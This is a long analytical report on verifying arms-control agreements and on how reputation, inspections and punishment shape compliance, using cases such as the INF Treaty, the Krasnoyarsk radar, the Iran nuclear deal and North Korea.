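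The INF Treaty covered smaller missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night, so it needed inspectors. American negotiators first asked for access "anytime, anywhere". As agreement came closer, officials in Washington realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to enter sensitive American factories, and the CIA suggested dropping inspections. In the appendix, Coe and Vaynman describe the eventual solution at one Soviet plant that made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had identical first stages, so American engineers designed a scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage through the missile's container and revealed little else. Soviet political leaders had concluded that their generals were more afraid of exposing disorder and incompetence than of losing military secrets.

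These three rivalries account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The Iraqi and interwar cases cover nearly all the agreements the parties might have made, whereas the Cold War evidence rests mainly on two pairs of negotiations that Coe and Vaynman selected. Still, the documents show officials weighing what inspectors would find against what inspections would give away, which is more persuasive than a model that only fits the outcomes.

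### Technologies that resist inspection

Some weapons are much easier to inspect safely than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute this to how a technology's military and civilian uses are related. Almost every military technology has some civilian use, so merely having one cannot explain why some agreements succeed and others fail.

They start with distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. This depends on what the equipment looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. When the two uses are hard to tell apart, monitoring has to be more intrusive. They then consider integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

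| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Few obstacles: long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements rely on intelligence or restricted inspections: warships, aircraft |
| Military use hard to recognise | Agreements need intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate: nuclear technology | Almost no agreements: cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970 |

The purpose of a nuclear program is hard to judge because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. But nuclear plants are separate from most other military activity, so inspecting one reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets. They also recognized that inspections would reassure Soviet leaders that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give them less reason to attack.

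Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right combination a "dead zone". Their main example is weapons that attack satellites. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies and businesses increasingly depended on satellites. Three rounds of American-Soviet talks on banning such weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Poor relations partly explain these failures, but the same two governments signed a missile agreement in 1979 and the INF Treaty in 1987. The comparison is useful because the states and the period are the same and only the technology differs.

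The two articles disagree about why the missile freeze failed in 1964 and SALT I succeeded. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe note that American intelligence had already located the main Soviet space-launch sites by 1962, but the Soviet space programme used the same rockets and launch pads as the military. By the early 1970s only the military missiles were in silos, so a photograph of a silo was no longer ambiguous. Both changes probably helped. The Krasnoyarsk dispute suggests that sharper pictures are of limited use when the accused state has an innocent explanation for what they show.

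Of the five technologies in the dead zone, only biotechnology is covered by an arms-control treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe count this as support for their theory because the convention's verification problems made it a poor agreement. That reading is a little generous, since the theory predicts no agreement at all, but the theory does explain why the convention has no inspectors. The convention still had none after the Soviet programme was exposed. According to Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's 2012 history of the programme, cited by Coe and Vaynman, the United States passed up the chance of routine inspections in Russia primarily to protect its own biological defence work. States do sometimes sign treaties that nobody can check, but reputation is least able to replace inspectors in those cases, because outsiders have so little evidence to judge by.

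Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone too, although whether this applies to training runs depends on how well outsiders can track the chips. For such technologies, they suggest limiting what states do rather than what they possess. They acknowledge that others could then respond only after the harm was done. Violations may also be harder to attribute, because a cyberattack may be harder to trace than a forbidden radar, which stands on a known state's territory.

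### How much an alarm proves

In Coe and Vaynman's model, A sometimes misses cheating but never detects cheating that hasn't happened. They say a modest rate of false alarms would leave their main results intact, but a higher rate makes deals harder to sustain because a complying state may be punished anyway. False alarms matter even more for reputation, since third states have to decide what to believe.

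Suppose that 10% of states are cheating on a treaty. Monitoring raises an alarm for 80% of the cheats and, by mistake, for 5% of the states that comply. Out of 1,000 imaginary states, 100 are cheating and set off 80 alarms. The other 900 set off 45. The chance that an alarm points to a cheat is therefore

80 / (80 + 45) = 64%

If the false-alarm rate is 20%, the complying states set off 180 alarms, and the chance that an accused state has cheated falls to 80/260, or 31%. Monitoring catches as many cheats as before.

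This weakens deterrence because partners have less reason to punish a state after an alarm, and the state has less to gain by complying when it may set off an alarm anyway. The table below shows the combined effect. It assumes that conclusive proof of cheating would reduce the value of a state's future agreements by 18, as in the earlier example, and that the loss is proportional to partners' suspicion.

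| False alarms among complying states | Chance of cheating after an alarm | Chance of cheating after no alarm | Largest gain that reputation can deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 2.2% | 14.1 |
| 5% | 64% | 2.3% | 8.3 |
| 20% | 31% | 2.7% | 3.0 |

In the middle row, an alarm raises suspicion from 2.3% to 64%, and the state loses about 11.1 as a result. Cheating raises the chance of an alarm by 75 percentage points, from 5% to 80%, so the expected loss from cheating is 0.75 × 11.1, or 8.3. In the bottom row, the expected loss is only 3.0. A government that could gain 5 by cheating would therefore comply in the middle row and cheat in the bottom row.

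Some partners may wait for better proof. If 5% of complying states set off false alarms, a second alarm from an independent source raises the probability that a state is cheating to 97%. If 20% do, two alarms raise it only to 64%, the same as one alarm at the 5% rate. But many second alarms are not independent. Two intelligence agencies that study the same photograph can make the same mistake.

Honest observers can also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. If false alarms occur 5% of the time, an ally that saw a 2% chance of cheating will raise its estimate to 25% after an alarm, while a rival that started at 40% will raise its estimate to 91%. The rival will demand consequences while the ally asks for more evidence, and the accused state can exploit the split by offering an innocent explanation, as the Soviet Union did when it blamed contaminated meat. If the evidence also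 doesn't show which of two equally likely states was responsible, a 64% chance that one of them cheated means only a 32% chance that either particular state is guilty.

Third states may never see the evidence. Coe and Vaynman cite work by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson on why a government that discovers cheating may keep quiet. Publishing the proof can make the next violation harder to catch, for instance by showing the cheat what to hide, and news of cheating may lead other members to stop complying. A can use a secret discovery to put pressure on B in private, but C doesn't learn of the cheating, so B's reputation with C stays the same.

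### Why good reputations fade

A good reputation also makes each new piece of evidence count for less, which can eventually undermine the reputation. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that when monitoring is imperfect, a player cannot permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that goes against its immediate interest.

In the model, applied to treaties, a state is either a committed type, which always complies, or an ordinary type, which complies only when it benefits from doing so. Its partners don't know which type it is and see only unreliable signals of what it does. At first, an ordinary state can gain a good deal by behaving like a committed one, because its partners then treat it better.

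After many good signals, the partners are nearly certain that the state is committed, so they dismiss a single bad signal as a probable error. By the arithmetic above, an alarm raises their suspicion from 10% to 64%, but from 0.1% to only 1.6%. A small violation then does the state almost no harm, so an ordinary state will sometimes commit one. Over time, its violations produce more bad signals than errors alone could explain, and its partners work out that it is not committed. If monitoring were perfect, the first violation would reveal this, and the fear of being found out could keep the state from cheating indefinitely.

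The theorem implies that states will be tempted by violations like the small excesses in tonnage that British naval officials expected spies to miss. It applies less well to a single large violation such as the Krasnoyarsk radar, which was clearly visible to satellites and was disputed because of its purpose.

The theorem has limits as an account of treaties. It describes what happens eventually, but does not show whether this takes five years or five hundred. In the main version, each partner deals with the state only once, whereas real governments negotiate with the same rivals for decades. Cripps and colleagues do give conditions under which the result still holds for lasting partners. The theorem also does not apply to a state that would choose to comply as long as its partner did, such as one that valued a lead at only 2 in the earlier missile example.

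The result also depends on the state's type never changing. Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations can have lasting effects if something keeps renewing the partners' uncertainty, and they point to models in which a player's type changes over time. Elections and coups could renew that uncertainty about states. A new government would then have a reason to prove itself, provided that its partners judged it by its own conduct rather than by its predecessor's record.

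## How far the damage spreads across treaties and governments

In the running example, state C is negotiating a chemical-weapons ban with B when it learns that B has hidden missiles. The reputational argument holds here only if C concludes that B will also be less reliable about chemical weapons. Many writers assumed that C would, because they thought each state had a single reputation that any violation damages. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that C often has good reason to draw a much narrower conclusion.

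### One state, several reputations

Downs, a political scientist, and Jones, a mathematician, start from the fact that the same state often keeps some agreements much better than others. When they wrote, the United States paid what it owed to NATO but was behind on its UN dues. Officials at each organisation knew both records but planned according to how the United States had treated their own organisation.

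Downs and Jones explain this by the cost of keeping an agreement, which rises and falls for different reasons in different agreements. A recession makes it harder for a government to keep its tariffs low, but may have no effect on its promises about pesticides. A state complies as long as the agreement is worth more to it than compliance costs at the time. After a violation, others should therefore lower their expectations only for agreements that meet two conditions:

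- The same or similar shocks raise the cost of complying with them.
- The violator values them as much as the agreement it broke, or less.

To see why value matters, suppose a state has three security agreements, worth 2, 5 and 9 to it, and a budget crisis raises the cost of keeping each one to 6. The state breaks the first two and keeps the third. A partner that sees it break the agreement worth 5 can infer that the one worth 2 is also in danger, but has much less reason to fear for the one worth 9. The partner should still worry a little, because a cost above 5 is closer to 9 than usual, so the condition about value is better treated as a matter of degree.

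In 1993 a small group of armed Haitians stopped American troops from landing in Port-au-Prince on a UN mission, and a US policymaker lamented the damage to the country's credibility. Downs and Jones doubt that anyone rushed to reassure Germany that the United States would still defend it, because no German official would have thought Washington valued the two commitments equally. Similarly, the United States and the European Union quarrelled over banana imports while fighting Yugoslavia together.

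One implication is that reputation protects weak states least, although they need it most. Governments tend to value their agreements with powerful partners most, so those partners learn little when a government cheats a weak one. Other weak states learn more, because the violator probably values its agreements with them no more highly. This applies to agreements such as alliances and trade deals, where a state can cheat one partner and not another. In a treaty like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a violation affects every member, so the damage to the violator's reputation depends on how much it values the treaty as a whole.

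The theory supports the reputational argument for arms control more than it first appears to. Downs and Jones expect reputation to improve compliance most in trade and security, because a shock such as a war scare can affect many kinds of agreement at once. They also point out that states have few occasions to honour a defensive alliance, so other states take longer to learn which security promises a state keeps. Until they do, a single violation may lead them to doubt all of that state's security promises.

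Even within arms control, though, the damage from a violation may not spread far. The United States announced in 2014 that Russia had tested a missile forbidden by the INF Treaty, but in 2021 it agreed to extend New START by five years. Downs and Jones's theory can explain this, since Russian leaders had complained about the INF Treaty since 2007 and seemed to value New START more. But New START also had inspections, whereas those under the INF Treaty had ended in 2001. American officials may have distrusted Russia's promises in general and extended the one agreement they could check for themselves.

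### States with no record

New states have the most to prove because nobody yet knows which promises they keep, as do new regimes that others see as a sharp break with the country's past. Downs and Jones expect potential partners to test such a state on agreements of modest importance before risking a major one. The state has good reason to comply as long as it expects the later agreements to be more valuable. Downs and Jones think this does little to raise compliance worldwide, because few states are in this position at any time and each soon acquires several separate reputations, as other states do.

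Keeping a low-stakes agreement may also reveal little about whether a state will keep a high-stakes one. Downs and Jones draw on a model by the economist Joel Sobel, in which a player keeps its word while the stakes are low, then exploits the resulting trust once they are high. A rival that has faithfully announced its missile tests for ten years may therefore still cheat on a warhead limit. Gradual trust-building works better when each agreement is only slightly more tempting to break than the last.

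### Distrust or pressure

A state that responds to a violation by cutting cooperation on an unrelated subject may distrust the violator or may be trying to coerce it. Only distrust would be evidence that the violator has a single reputation across subjects. Downs and Jones suggest a way to tell the two motives apart. A distrustful state will pull back where another violation would hurt it most, while a state trying to coerce the violator will pull back where this hurts the violator most. The United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization over human rights, but did not threaten to keep China out of arms or environmental agreements. Downs and Jones read this as pressure, which this report calls retaliation. Most other states made no threat at all.

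Their evidence consists mostly of illustrations like these, and they concede that their theory requires observers to know a lot. C would have to know why B cheated and how highly B values each of its agreements, and rivals try to hide this information. If C cannot tell why B hid the missiles, it may be prudent for C to assume that B could cheat on a chemical-weapons ban for the same reason.

### Guzman's ripples and Brewster's Green government

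Guzman replied in his 2008 book that the damage is greatest for agreements similar to the one the state broke and weaker for less similar ones, but that it still reaches agreements on other subjects. He reasoned that a violator has given up future benefits for an immediate one, so it probably cares less about the future than others had thought. Such impatience would make all its promises less reliable.

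Some invented figures show how breaking one agreement can change what C expects of B in others. Suppose one state in five is impatient and breaks any given agreement half the time, while patient states do so a tenth of the time. If C knows nothing else about B, it puts the chance that B will break a new agreement at 18%. After B commits one violation, C's estimate of the chance that B is impatient rises from 20% to 56%, and its estimate of the chance that B will break the next agreement rises to 32%. But if C knows that B faced an emergency in which patient and impatient states would have been equally likely to cheat, C learns nothing about B's patience, and its estimate for the next agreement stays at 18%.

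Brewster gives an example in which a violation should make some partners more confident that a government will keep its agreements with them. A newly elected Green government might break a trade agreement that restricts environmental regulation, but keep environmental treaties better than its predecessor did. Its aims differ from the previous government's, but it may be no less patient or respectful of the law. Similarly, in arms control, a government that exceeds a missile limit because it fears its neighbour may, for the same reason, be keener on a chemical-weapons ban that binds that neighbour.

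Brewster's example refutes the claim that every violation lowers trust everywhere. It works because outsiders can see from public elections and party programmes why the government changed course. When outsiders can't see the reason, Guzman's view that the damage to trust spreads is a sensible default. This is usually the case with secret arms programmes, although the damage that spreads may still be too small to change the terms that C offers.

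### Blaming the leader or the country

The Green government also raises the question of whose reputation a violation damages. As noted above, Brewster argues that leaders discount losses that will come after they leave office. She adds that other governments may expect the winner of an election to behave differently. If they do, the country's reputation recovers faster and a violation does less harm.

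Brewster illustrates this with the Bush administration's treatment of prisoners at Guantanamo Bay, which many commentators thought had damaged America's reputation for obeying international law. If foreign governments blamed the administration's views, a new president could repair the damage fairly easily. Repair would take longer if they blamed what American voters were willing to support, because voters would have to elect moderate leaders several times. If they blamed the freedom the US constitution gives presidents in wartime, repair might require constitutional change or many years of consistent restraint.

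However, blaming the leader rather than the country does not necessarily weaken deterrence. In the earlier numerical example, a leader with two years left in office expected to lose about 1.7 by cheating. He loses the same amount either way, because the difference falls on his successors, whose losses he already ignores. Personal blame also gives the next leader a fresh reputation to protect, whereas a leader who inherits a bad name he cannot repair has little reason to protect it.

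In *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* (2011), the lawyer Andrew Blandford objects that Brewster's point fits some countries poorly. He notes that the real decision-makers in China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had stayed much the same for a long time. He also thinks that outsiders find foreign politics hard to read, so they will rarely revise their view of a state just because its government has changed, and will wait for strong evidence that the new one complies. This is plausible for rivals, who have more to lose by trusting too early than too late.

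### The Iran nuclear deal

Iran and the United States have both abandoned their commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal, and each has accused the other of bad faith. Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China were also parties. The deal limited Iran's enriched uranium to 300 kg and its enrichment level to 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% typical of weapons. In return, the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted sanctions.

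President Trump left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year. From mid-2019 it exceeded them in announced steps, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60% and restricted inspections. Iran defended these steps as reciprocity, citing a clause that let a party stop meeting its commitments if others failed to meet theirs.

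In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran two days before planned American-Iranian talks, and the United States then bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. That August, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of significant non-performance and triggered the 2015 nuclear deal's "snapback" procedure. It restores the old UN sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council votes to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop it. The sanctions returned in late September. Iran, Russia and China called this legally void, and the deal is now defunct.

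The two sides drew opposite lessons. Trump said in 2018 that Iran's promise to pursue only peaceful nuclear energy had been a lie. The documents he relied on, which Israel had taken from a Tehran archive, mainly concerned weapons work from before the deal. Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, said in February 2025 that experience had shown that talks with Washington were unwise, and pointed out that Trump, who had torn up the deal, was president again. The European governments based their case on Iran's uranium stockpile and its restrictions on inspectors. Iran answered that they had lost the right to complain by failing to deliver the trade it had been promised.

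These statements are weak evidence that anyone learned anything. Khamenei had distrusted the United States long before 2018, and Trump had campaigned against the deal before he saw the Israeli documents. Leaders who have decided against an agreement have a strong incentive to call the other side untrustworthy.

Iran's demands in later talks are more revealing. When the Biden administration tried to revive the deal in 2021 and 2022, Iranian negotiators demanded a guarantee that no later president would leave it again. American officials replied that they could not give one. If Iran had blamed Trump alone, a new president who wanted the deal back should have largely removed the problem. The demand suggests that Iran blamed a political system in which one president can undo another's commitments, which is the case Brewster considers hardest to repair. Still, the Iranians may also have used the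 demand as a bargaining tool, and the talks failed over other disputes as well.

The State Department told Congress in 2015 that the Iran deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement but a set of political commitments. That year, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could end it "with the stroke of a pen". On Guzman's account, a state loses little reputation by doing what others already expected, so the American exit should have damaged trust in ratified treaties less than trust in other political commitments. A treaty would have been harder to conclude, since it needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. It also would not have given Iran the guarantee it wanted, because a president could still withdraw, as George W. Bush did from the ABM Treaty without a vote in Congress.

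The Trump administration plainly placed little value on the Iran nuclear deal. Downs and Jones's conditions therefore suggest that leaving it gave other states little reason to doubt American commitments to NATO, but more reason to doubt those under a possible nuclear deal with North Korea. Kim Jong Un still met Trump in Singapore five weeks after the exit and signed a joint statement with him, so the exit evidently did not put Kim off negotiating. But the statement contained no detailed limits or inspections, so it doesn't show that he would have relied on an American promise when much was at stake.

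### Reputation for resolve

When Trump announced the exit, he also said that the United States "no longer makes empty threats". He was claiming a reputation for resolve in a speech that gave other governments a reason to doubt that America would keep its agreements. Political scientists have studied resolve far more than compliance, and writers on treaties sometimes use the findings on resolve without checking whether they apply to compliance.

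In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer examined crises before the First World War. He argued that people tend to attribute the other side's conduct to its character when they dislike it and to its circumstances when they like it. A rival that stands firm therefore seems resolute by nature, while one that backs down seems to have had no choice and so does not gain a reputation for weakness.

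Mercer's finding that rivals rarely acquire a reputation for weakness does not transfer to treaties, because states welcome an opponent's retreat but not its cheating. His psychological theory suggests that rivals will readily blame a treaty violation on the violator's character and attribute compliance to circumstances. A state could then easily lose a good reputation with its rivals but would struggle to earn one. Fear of losing that reputation might keep a trusted state honest, but it would not restrain a state that its rivals already distrust.

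Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), concluded that leaders in the crises of the late 1930s and those over Berlin and Cuba judged threats by the present balance of power and interests, and paid little attention to whether the other side had carried out earlier threats. Governments may still consider a state's record on treaties. Leaders in a crisis can see much of the other side's military strength, but a treaty partner has to judge conduct that may be secret, and has less to go on besides the record and inspections. Press's reasoning applies better when outsiders can tell whether a treaty still suits a state, because the state's past then adds little, much as Downs and Jones would expect.

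Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo disagreed with Mercer and Press in a 2015 article in *International Organization*. They argued that earlier scholars, by studying crises, had missed the disputes that a strong reputation prevents. In their statistical analysis, states that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. This is good evidence that governments remember each other's conduct, and the effect extended beyond the circumstances of the original dispute. But backing down breaks no agreement, and facing a military challenge is different from getting worse terms in a treaty, so the finding cannot show that states that cheat suffer the consequences Guzman describes.

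Downs and Jones agree with Mercer that a state can have several contradictory reputations. Unlike him, they think this fits with rational calculation, because states have good reason to expect different conduct when the burdens and stakes differ.

### Violations as a sign of danger

Blandford uses Mercer's psychological theory to argue that security violations do more harm than Guzman allows. Governments that see a violator as a threat arm themselves and form alliances against it, and they may also refuse it informal help, such as votes at the UN or permission to fly over their territory.

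Blandford's explanation relies on the game-theory concept of a focal point, a solution that people settle on because it stands out and they expect others to notice it too. Governments often disagree about whether a rival's new weapons are dangerous. If the rival has promised in writing not to build them, the promise sets a clear limit that they all know. By breaking it, the rival shows that it does not mean to be bound by limits it once accepted, and worried governments can respond together without first agreeing on how many weapons are too many.

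If he is right, the limits Downs and Jones put on how far the damage spreads matter less in security. C can join an alliance against B while still signing the ban, simply because it fears B, even if it does not believe that B will cheat on chemical weapons.

It is hard to separate the effect of violating a treaty from the effect of having the weapons. India and North Korea offer a rough comparison. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its nuclear tests in 1998 did not violate it. The United States imposed sanctions but lifted most of them within three years, and signed an agreement on civilian nuclear trade with India in 2008. North Korea had broken the treaty before announcing its exit, and the Security Council has sanctioned it since its first test in 2006. The contrast fits Blandford's argument, but the United States also wanted India as a partner and already saw North Korea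 as an enemy.

Blandford accepts that violations stop being a useful signal when governments no longer take the agreement seriously. Britain and France did not respond with force when Germany reintroduced conscription in 1935 and sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, although the Treaty of Versailles forbade both. By then many people in Britain thought the treaty had been too harsh, so breaking it did not seem to prove that Germany was dangerous.

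### New governments and new agreements

Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval can give a state known for cheating another chance at an arms-control agreement. By upheaval she means events such as a change of leader, a reshuffle of senior ministers or mass protests, which make outsiders less sure that the state's foreign policy will continue. Outsiders only need to lose confidence in their old judgment of the state; they don't need to believe that its new leaders are better.

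The scores from the missile example can illustrate this, though the calculation is not Vaynman's. State A gets 3 if both sides hold back, 1 if both build, and 0 if it holds back while B cheats. Suppose inspections lower A's score by 0.3 but expose cheating early enough for A to respond. A's score when B cheats then rises from 0 to 1, before the 0.3 is subtracted.

| Chance that B will comply | A's score with no agreement | Relying on B's restraint without inspections | Agreement with inspections |
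|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

A does best without an agreement when it is nearly sure that B will cheat, and inspections are a waste when it is nearly sure that B will comply. A closely inspected agreement is the best choice when A puts the chance of compliance at 50%. A change of government in B that raises A's estimate from 10% to 50% can thus make an agreement worthwhile, even though A still thinks B is as likely to cheat as to comply. Vaynman calls this path "risking". In the opposite path, which she calls "hedging", states that used to trust each other become less certain and replace an informal understanding with a written agreement that has light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports.

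Her main case is the INF Treaty. At a meeting with Reagan in September 1987, his advisers argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers, for their part, had noted that the Iran-Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections had weakened Reagan. The two governments signed the treaty that December, with extensive inspections, while they were still arguing about the Krasnoyarsk radar. A violation that Washington had already denounced therefore did not prevent a new agreement between the two states, though it may have strengthened the American case for inspections.

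The Iran deal, another of Vaynman's cases, followed a similar course. Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidency in 2013, and two years later his government concluded a closely monitored agreement that his predecessor had not obtained. The United States then elected Trump, who did not want the agreement. A change of government can make an agreement possible, and a later change can remove the leaders who promised to keep it.

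Vaynman's 2014 dissertation, on which the book builds, tested the idea on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. After allowing for other influences, she found that changes of leader and public unrest each made an agreement more likely. It is hard to tell from the statistics whether uncertainty was the reason, since a new leader may want an agreement more than the old one did. Gorbachev, for example, both changed Soviet policy and made it harder to predict. Under either explanation, governments sometimes set aside a rival's record when its leadership changes, especially if inspectors can check what the new leaders do.

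## What other states do after a violation is found

Distrust does not hurt a state if others keep signing agreements with it on the same terms. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a memorandum for the American research institute RAND, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He examined four possible consequences: a reaction from world opinion, a political reaction by the injured state, military measures to restore the balance, and measures that go beyond restoring it.

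In a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", Fred Iklé returned to the question of how states respond to violations. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts 2001) summarises and reassesses the article. Iklé expected little from world opinion because the public soon forgets. He thought that economic and political sanctions would impress cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and that the injured state might drop them to protect long-term policies it cared about more.

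The injured state could also rebuild the weapons it had given up. Iklé doubted that this would deter much, because a cheat gets ahead if it escapes detection and ends up level if it is caught. He described the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". This holds only if the cheat would have been just as content without the treaty. In the missile example, B gets 3 a year from mutual restraint and 1 from an arms race, so B loses 2 a year if A rebuilds.

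Iklé put more hope in measures that would leave the violator worse off than if there had been no treaty. After a violation, the injured state might decide that its rival was hostile, give up on negotiated limits, and spend heavily on weapons for years. But it would have to accept the higher spending and a more dangerous arms race, and the violator might doubt its willingness to do so.

The Krasnoyarsk radar supports his main point. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) reports that an illegal early-warning radar seemed very unlikely when the ABM Treaty was signed, because the other side was almost certain to detect one. Soviet leaders built it anyway, expecting a response they could tolerate.

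### Forty years of responses

By 2001 governments had many more ways to respond. Roberts lists specialised treaty bodies, sanctions aimed at individual companies, and the Security Council, which served as the last resort for several treaties. The worst offenders were now Iraq and North Korea, which were less dangerous to pressure than a superpower. Yet he found few cases of a violator returning to compliance without a change of regime.

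Roberts observed that the United States had joined more than 30 arms-control agreements since Iklé wrote, despite proven Soviet cheating. This is direct evidence against the premise that distrust leads to fewer agreements. Roberts infers that the violations, taken together, had never seemed serious enough to stop presidents from negotiating.

He also noticed that states cared mainly about violations that endangered them. Middle Eastern governments did little about North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments did little about Iraq's weapons. This is stronger evidence about retaliation than about reputation, since a state that won't join sanctions against a distant violator may still be wary of signing an agreement with it.

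Koch and colleagues compared responses to German violations of the Treaty of Versailles, the Soviet radar, Iraq's weapons programmes and North Korea's. Only the radar dispute ended peacefully with the violation corrected. In the other three cases, the violator generally cared more about breaking the rules than other states did about enforcing them. All four cases involve violations, so they can't show how often fear of the consequences prevents one. Koch and colleagues respond that arms-control agreements without any violations are rare.

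The dispute over the radar is also the best example of a state withholding an agreement until a violator complied. In August 1988 the United States declared that it could conclude no new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood. A year later the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it without conditions, and the two governments signed START I in 1991. Koch and colleagues credit American persistence, but doubt that it would have been enough without Gorbachev. The United States applied this pressure selectively, since Reagan had signed the INF Treaty in 1987 despite the radar.

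### Partners that nobody can replace

If Russia violates an arms-control agreement, the United States cannot turn to a more reliable partner, because only Russia can agree to reduce Russian warheads. Refusing to sign another agreement would punish Russia, but it would also leave Russian weapons without limits.

The same problem arises in treaties that aim at universal membership, which is why Brewster thought excluding a violator from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be self-defeating. After inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the treaty, and other governments worked to keep it in. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, the United States promised two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year, while North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium programme and remain a member. North Korea later broke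 that agreement too, and in 2005 five governments signed a joint statement with it that again offered energy aid.

North Korea's partners still took its record into account. They would deliver the reactors' key nuclear parts only after it had satisfied the inspectors about its past nuclear activities, and the 2005 statement called for both sides to act in step. North Korea's poor reputation therefore affected the order of the exchange. But its violations gave it something to bargain with, and the aid was worth more than what it had received for complying quietly.

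Some treaties give members benefits that a state loses if it is excluded. Roberts points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids members to sell certain industrially useful chemicals to states outside it. A state might comply so that it can keep buying them, although expelling it would also free it from the ban on chemical weapons.

Inspections give partners another reason to sign with a state they distrust. In the earlier calculation, A needed to see at least a 15% chance that B would comply to gain from an agreement with inspections, and at least a 33% chance to gain from one without them. If a violation cut A's estimate from 90% to 20%, A would therefore still gain from an agreement with inspections but not from one without them, and B's reputational loss would consist of having to admit inspectors.

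### Punishments that both sides want to end

After a violation, both sides may gain by starting again. The table below uses the scores from the missile example and a discount factor of 0.9. In every row but the first, B cheats for one year.

| What happens | Year 1 | Year 2 | Each later year | B's total, valued today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B keeps the treaty | B 3, A 3 | B 3, A 3 | B 3, A 3 | 30 |
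| B cheats, then both build for good | B 4, A 0 | B 1, A 1 | B 1, A 1 | 13 |
| B cheats, then both return to the treaty | B 4, A 0 | B 3, A 3 | B 3, A 3 | 31 |
| B cheats, then holds back for a year while A builds | B 4, A 0 | B 0, A 4 | B 3, A 3 | 28.3 |

A permanent arms race would be a powerful threat, since it would reduce B's total from 30 points to 13. But once B has cheated, A loses 2 points a year by carrying out the threat, so it has good reason to accept if B proposes going back to the treaty. If B expects A to accept, it will cheat, because it would then get 31 points instead of 30.

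In the late 1980s, game theorists, including Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin, looked for punishments that the two sides would not both want to cancel. In the last row, for example, A gets 4 while B makes amends, so A does not want to let B off early. B accepts because refusing for a year would give it only 1 and delay its return to 3.

The Soviet Union accepted something like a penalty when it agreed to demolish an expensive radar for nothing in return. A state is less likely to accept a penalty that leaves it weak for a year if its rival might attack during that time. Harsh terms can also lead to new violations. Koch and colleagues found that governments are more likely to break agreements that others forced on them, as Germany did after Versailles. Sanctions that never end give a violator no reason to reform. According to Roberts, American leaders hinted in the 1990s that sanctions on Iraq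 would stay until Saddam Hussein was gone, even if inspectors found the country free of banned weapons.

If state B violates an agreement, state A can agree to forgive it but can't simply decide to trust B's next promise. If reputation matters, a new agreement between them should therefore have more safeguards than the old one, such as more inspections, smaller first steps or later payment. If A only wanted to punish B, they can return to the old terms as soon as they reconcile.

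### Protecting the negotiations

Governments may also overlook cheating because they want the talks to continue. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that published both the four-case study and Dodge (2026), has long made this complaint. In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Dodge argues that American officials value negotiation for its own sake because they wrongly believe it improves relations with adversaries. In the foreword, the institute's co-founder Keith Payne says that Washington is therefore slow to call out violations or act on them, and keeps observing agreements long after the other side has stopped. Presidents who have presented a treaty as an achievement are also reluctant to admit that it is failing. Dodge proposes a "Red Team" of officials to challenge such thinking.

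The complaint is old. Roberts quotes Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, calling the commission where the superpowers discussed compliance with the ABM Treaty "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept".

If the critics are right, officials distrust the violator but act as though they trust it, and the violator learns that it can cheat safely. The radar dispute suggests that this is not inevitable. The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty and kept talking for six years while demanding that the radar come down. Perkovich notes that the Soviet Union eventually corrected the violation. If the United States had left the treaty in 1984, the Soviet Union would have been free to keep the radar and build more.

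Other states have a further reason for patience if a government cheats because the military balance has moved against it. Perkovich thinks keeping such a government in the treaty may require adjusting the limits. But a state could then cheat to get better terms.

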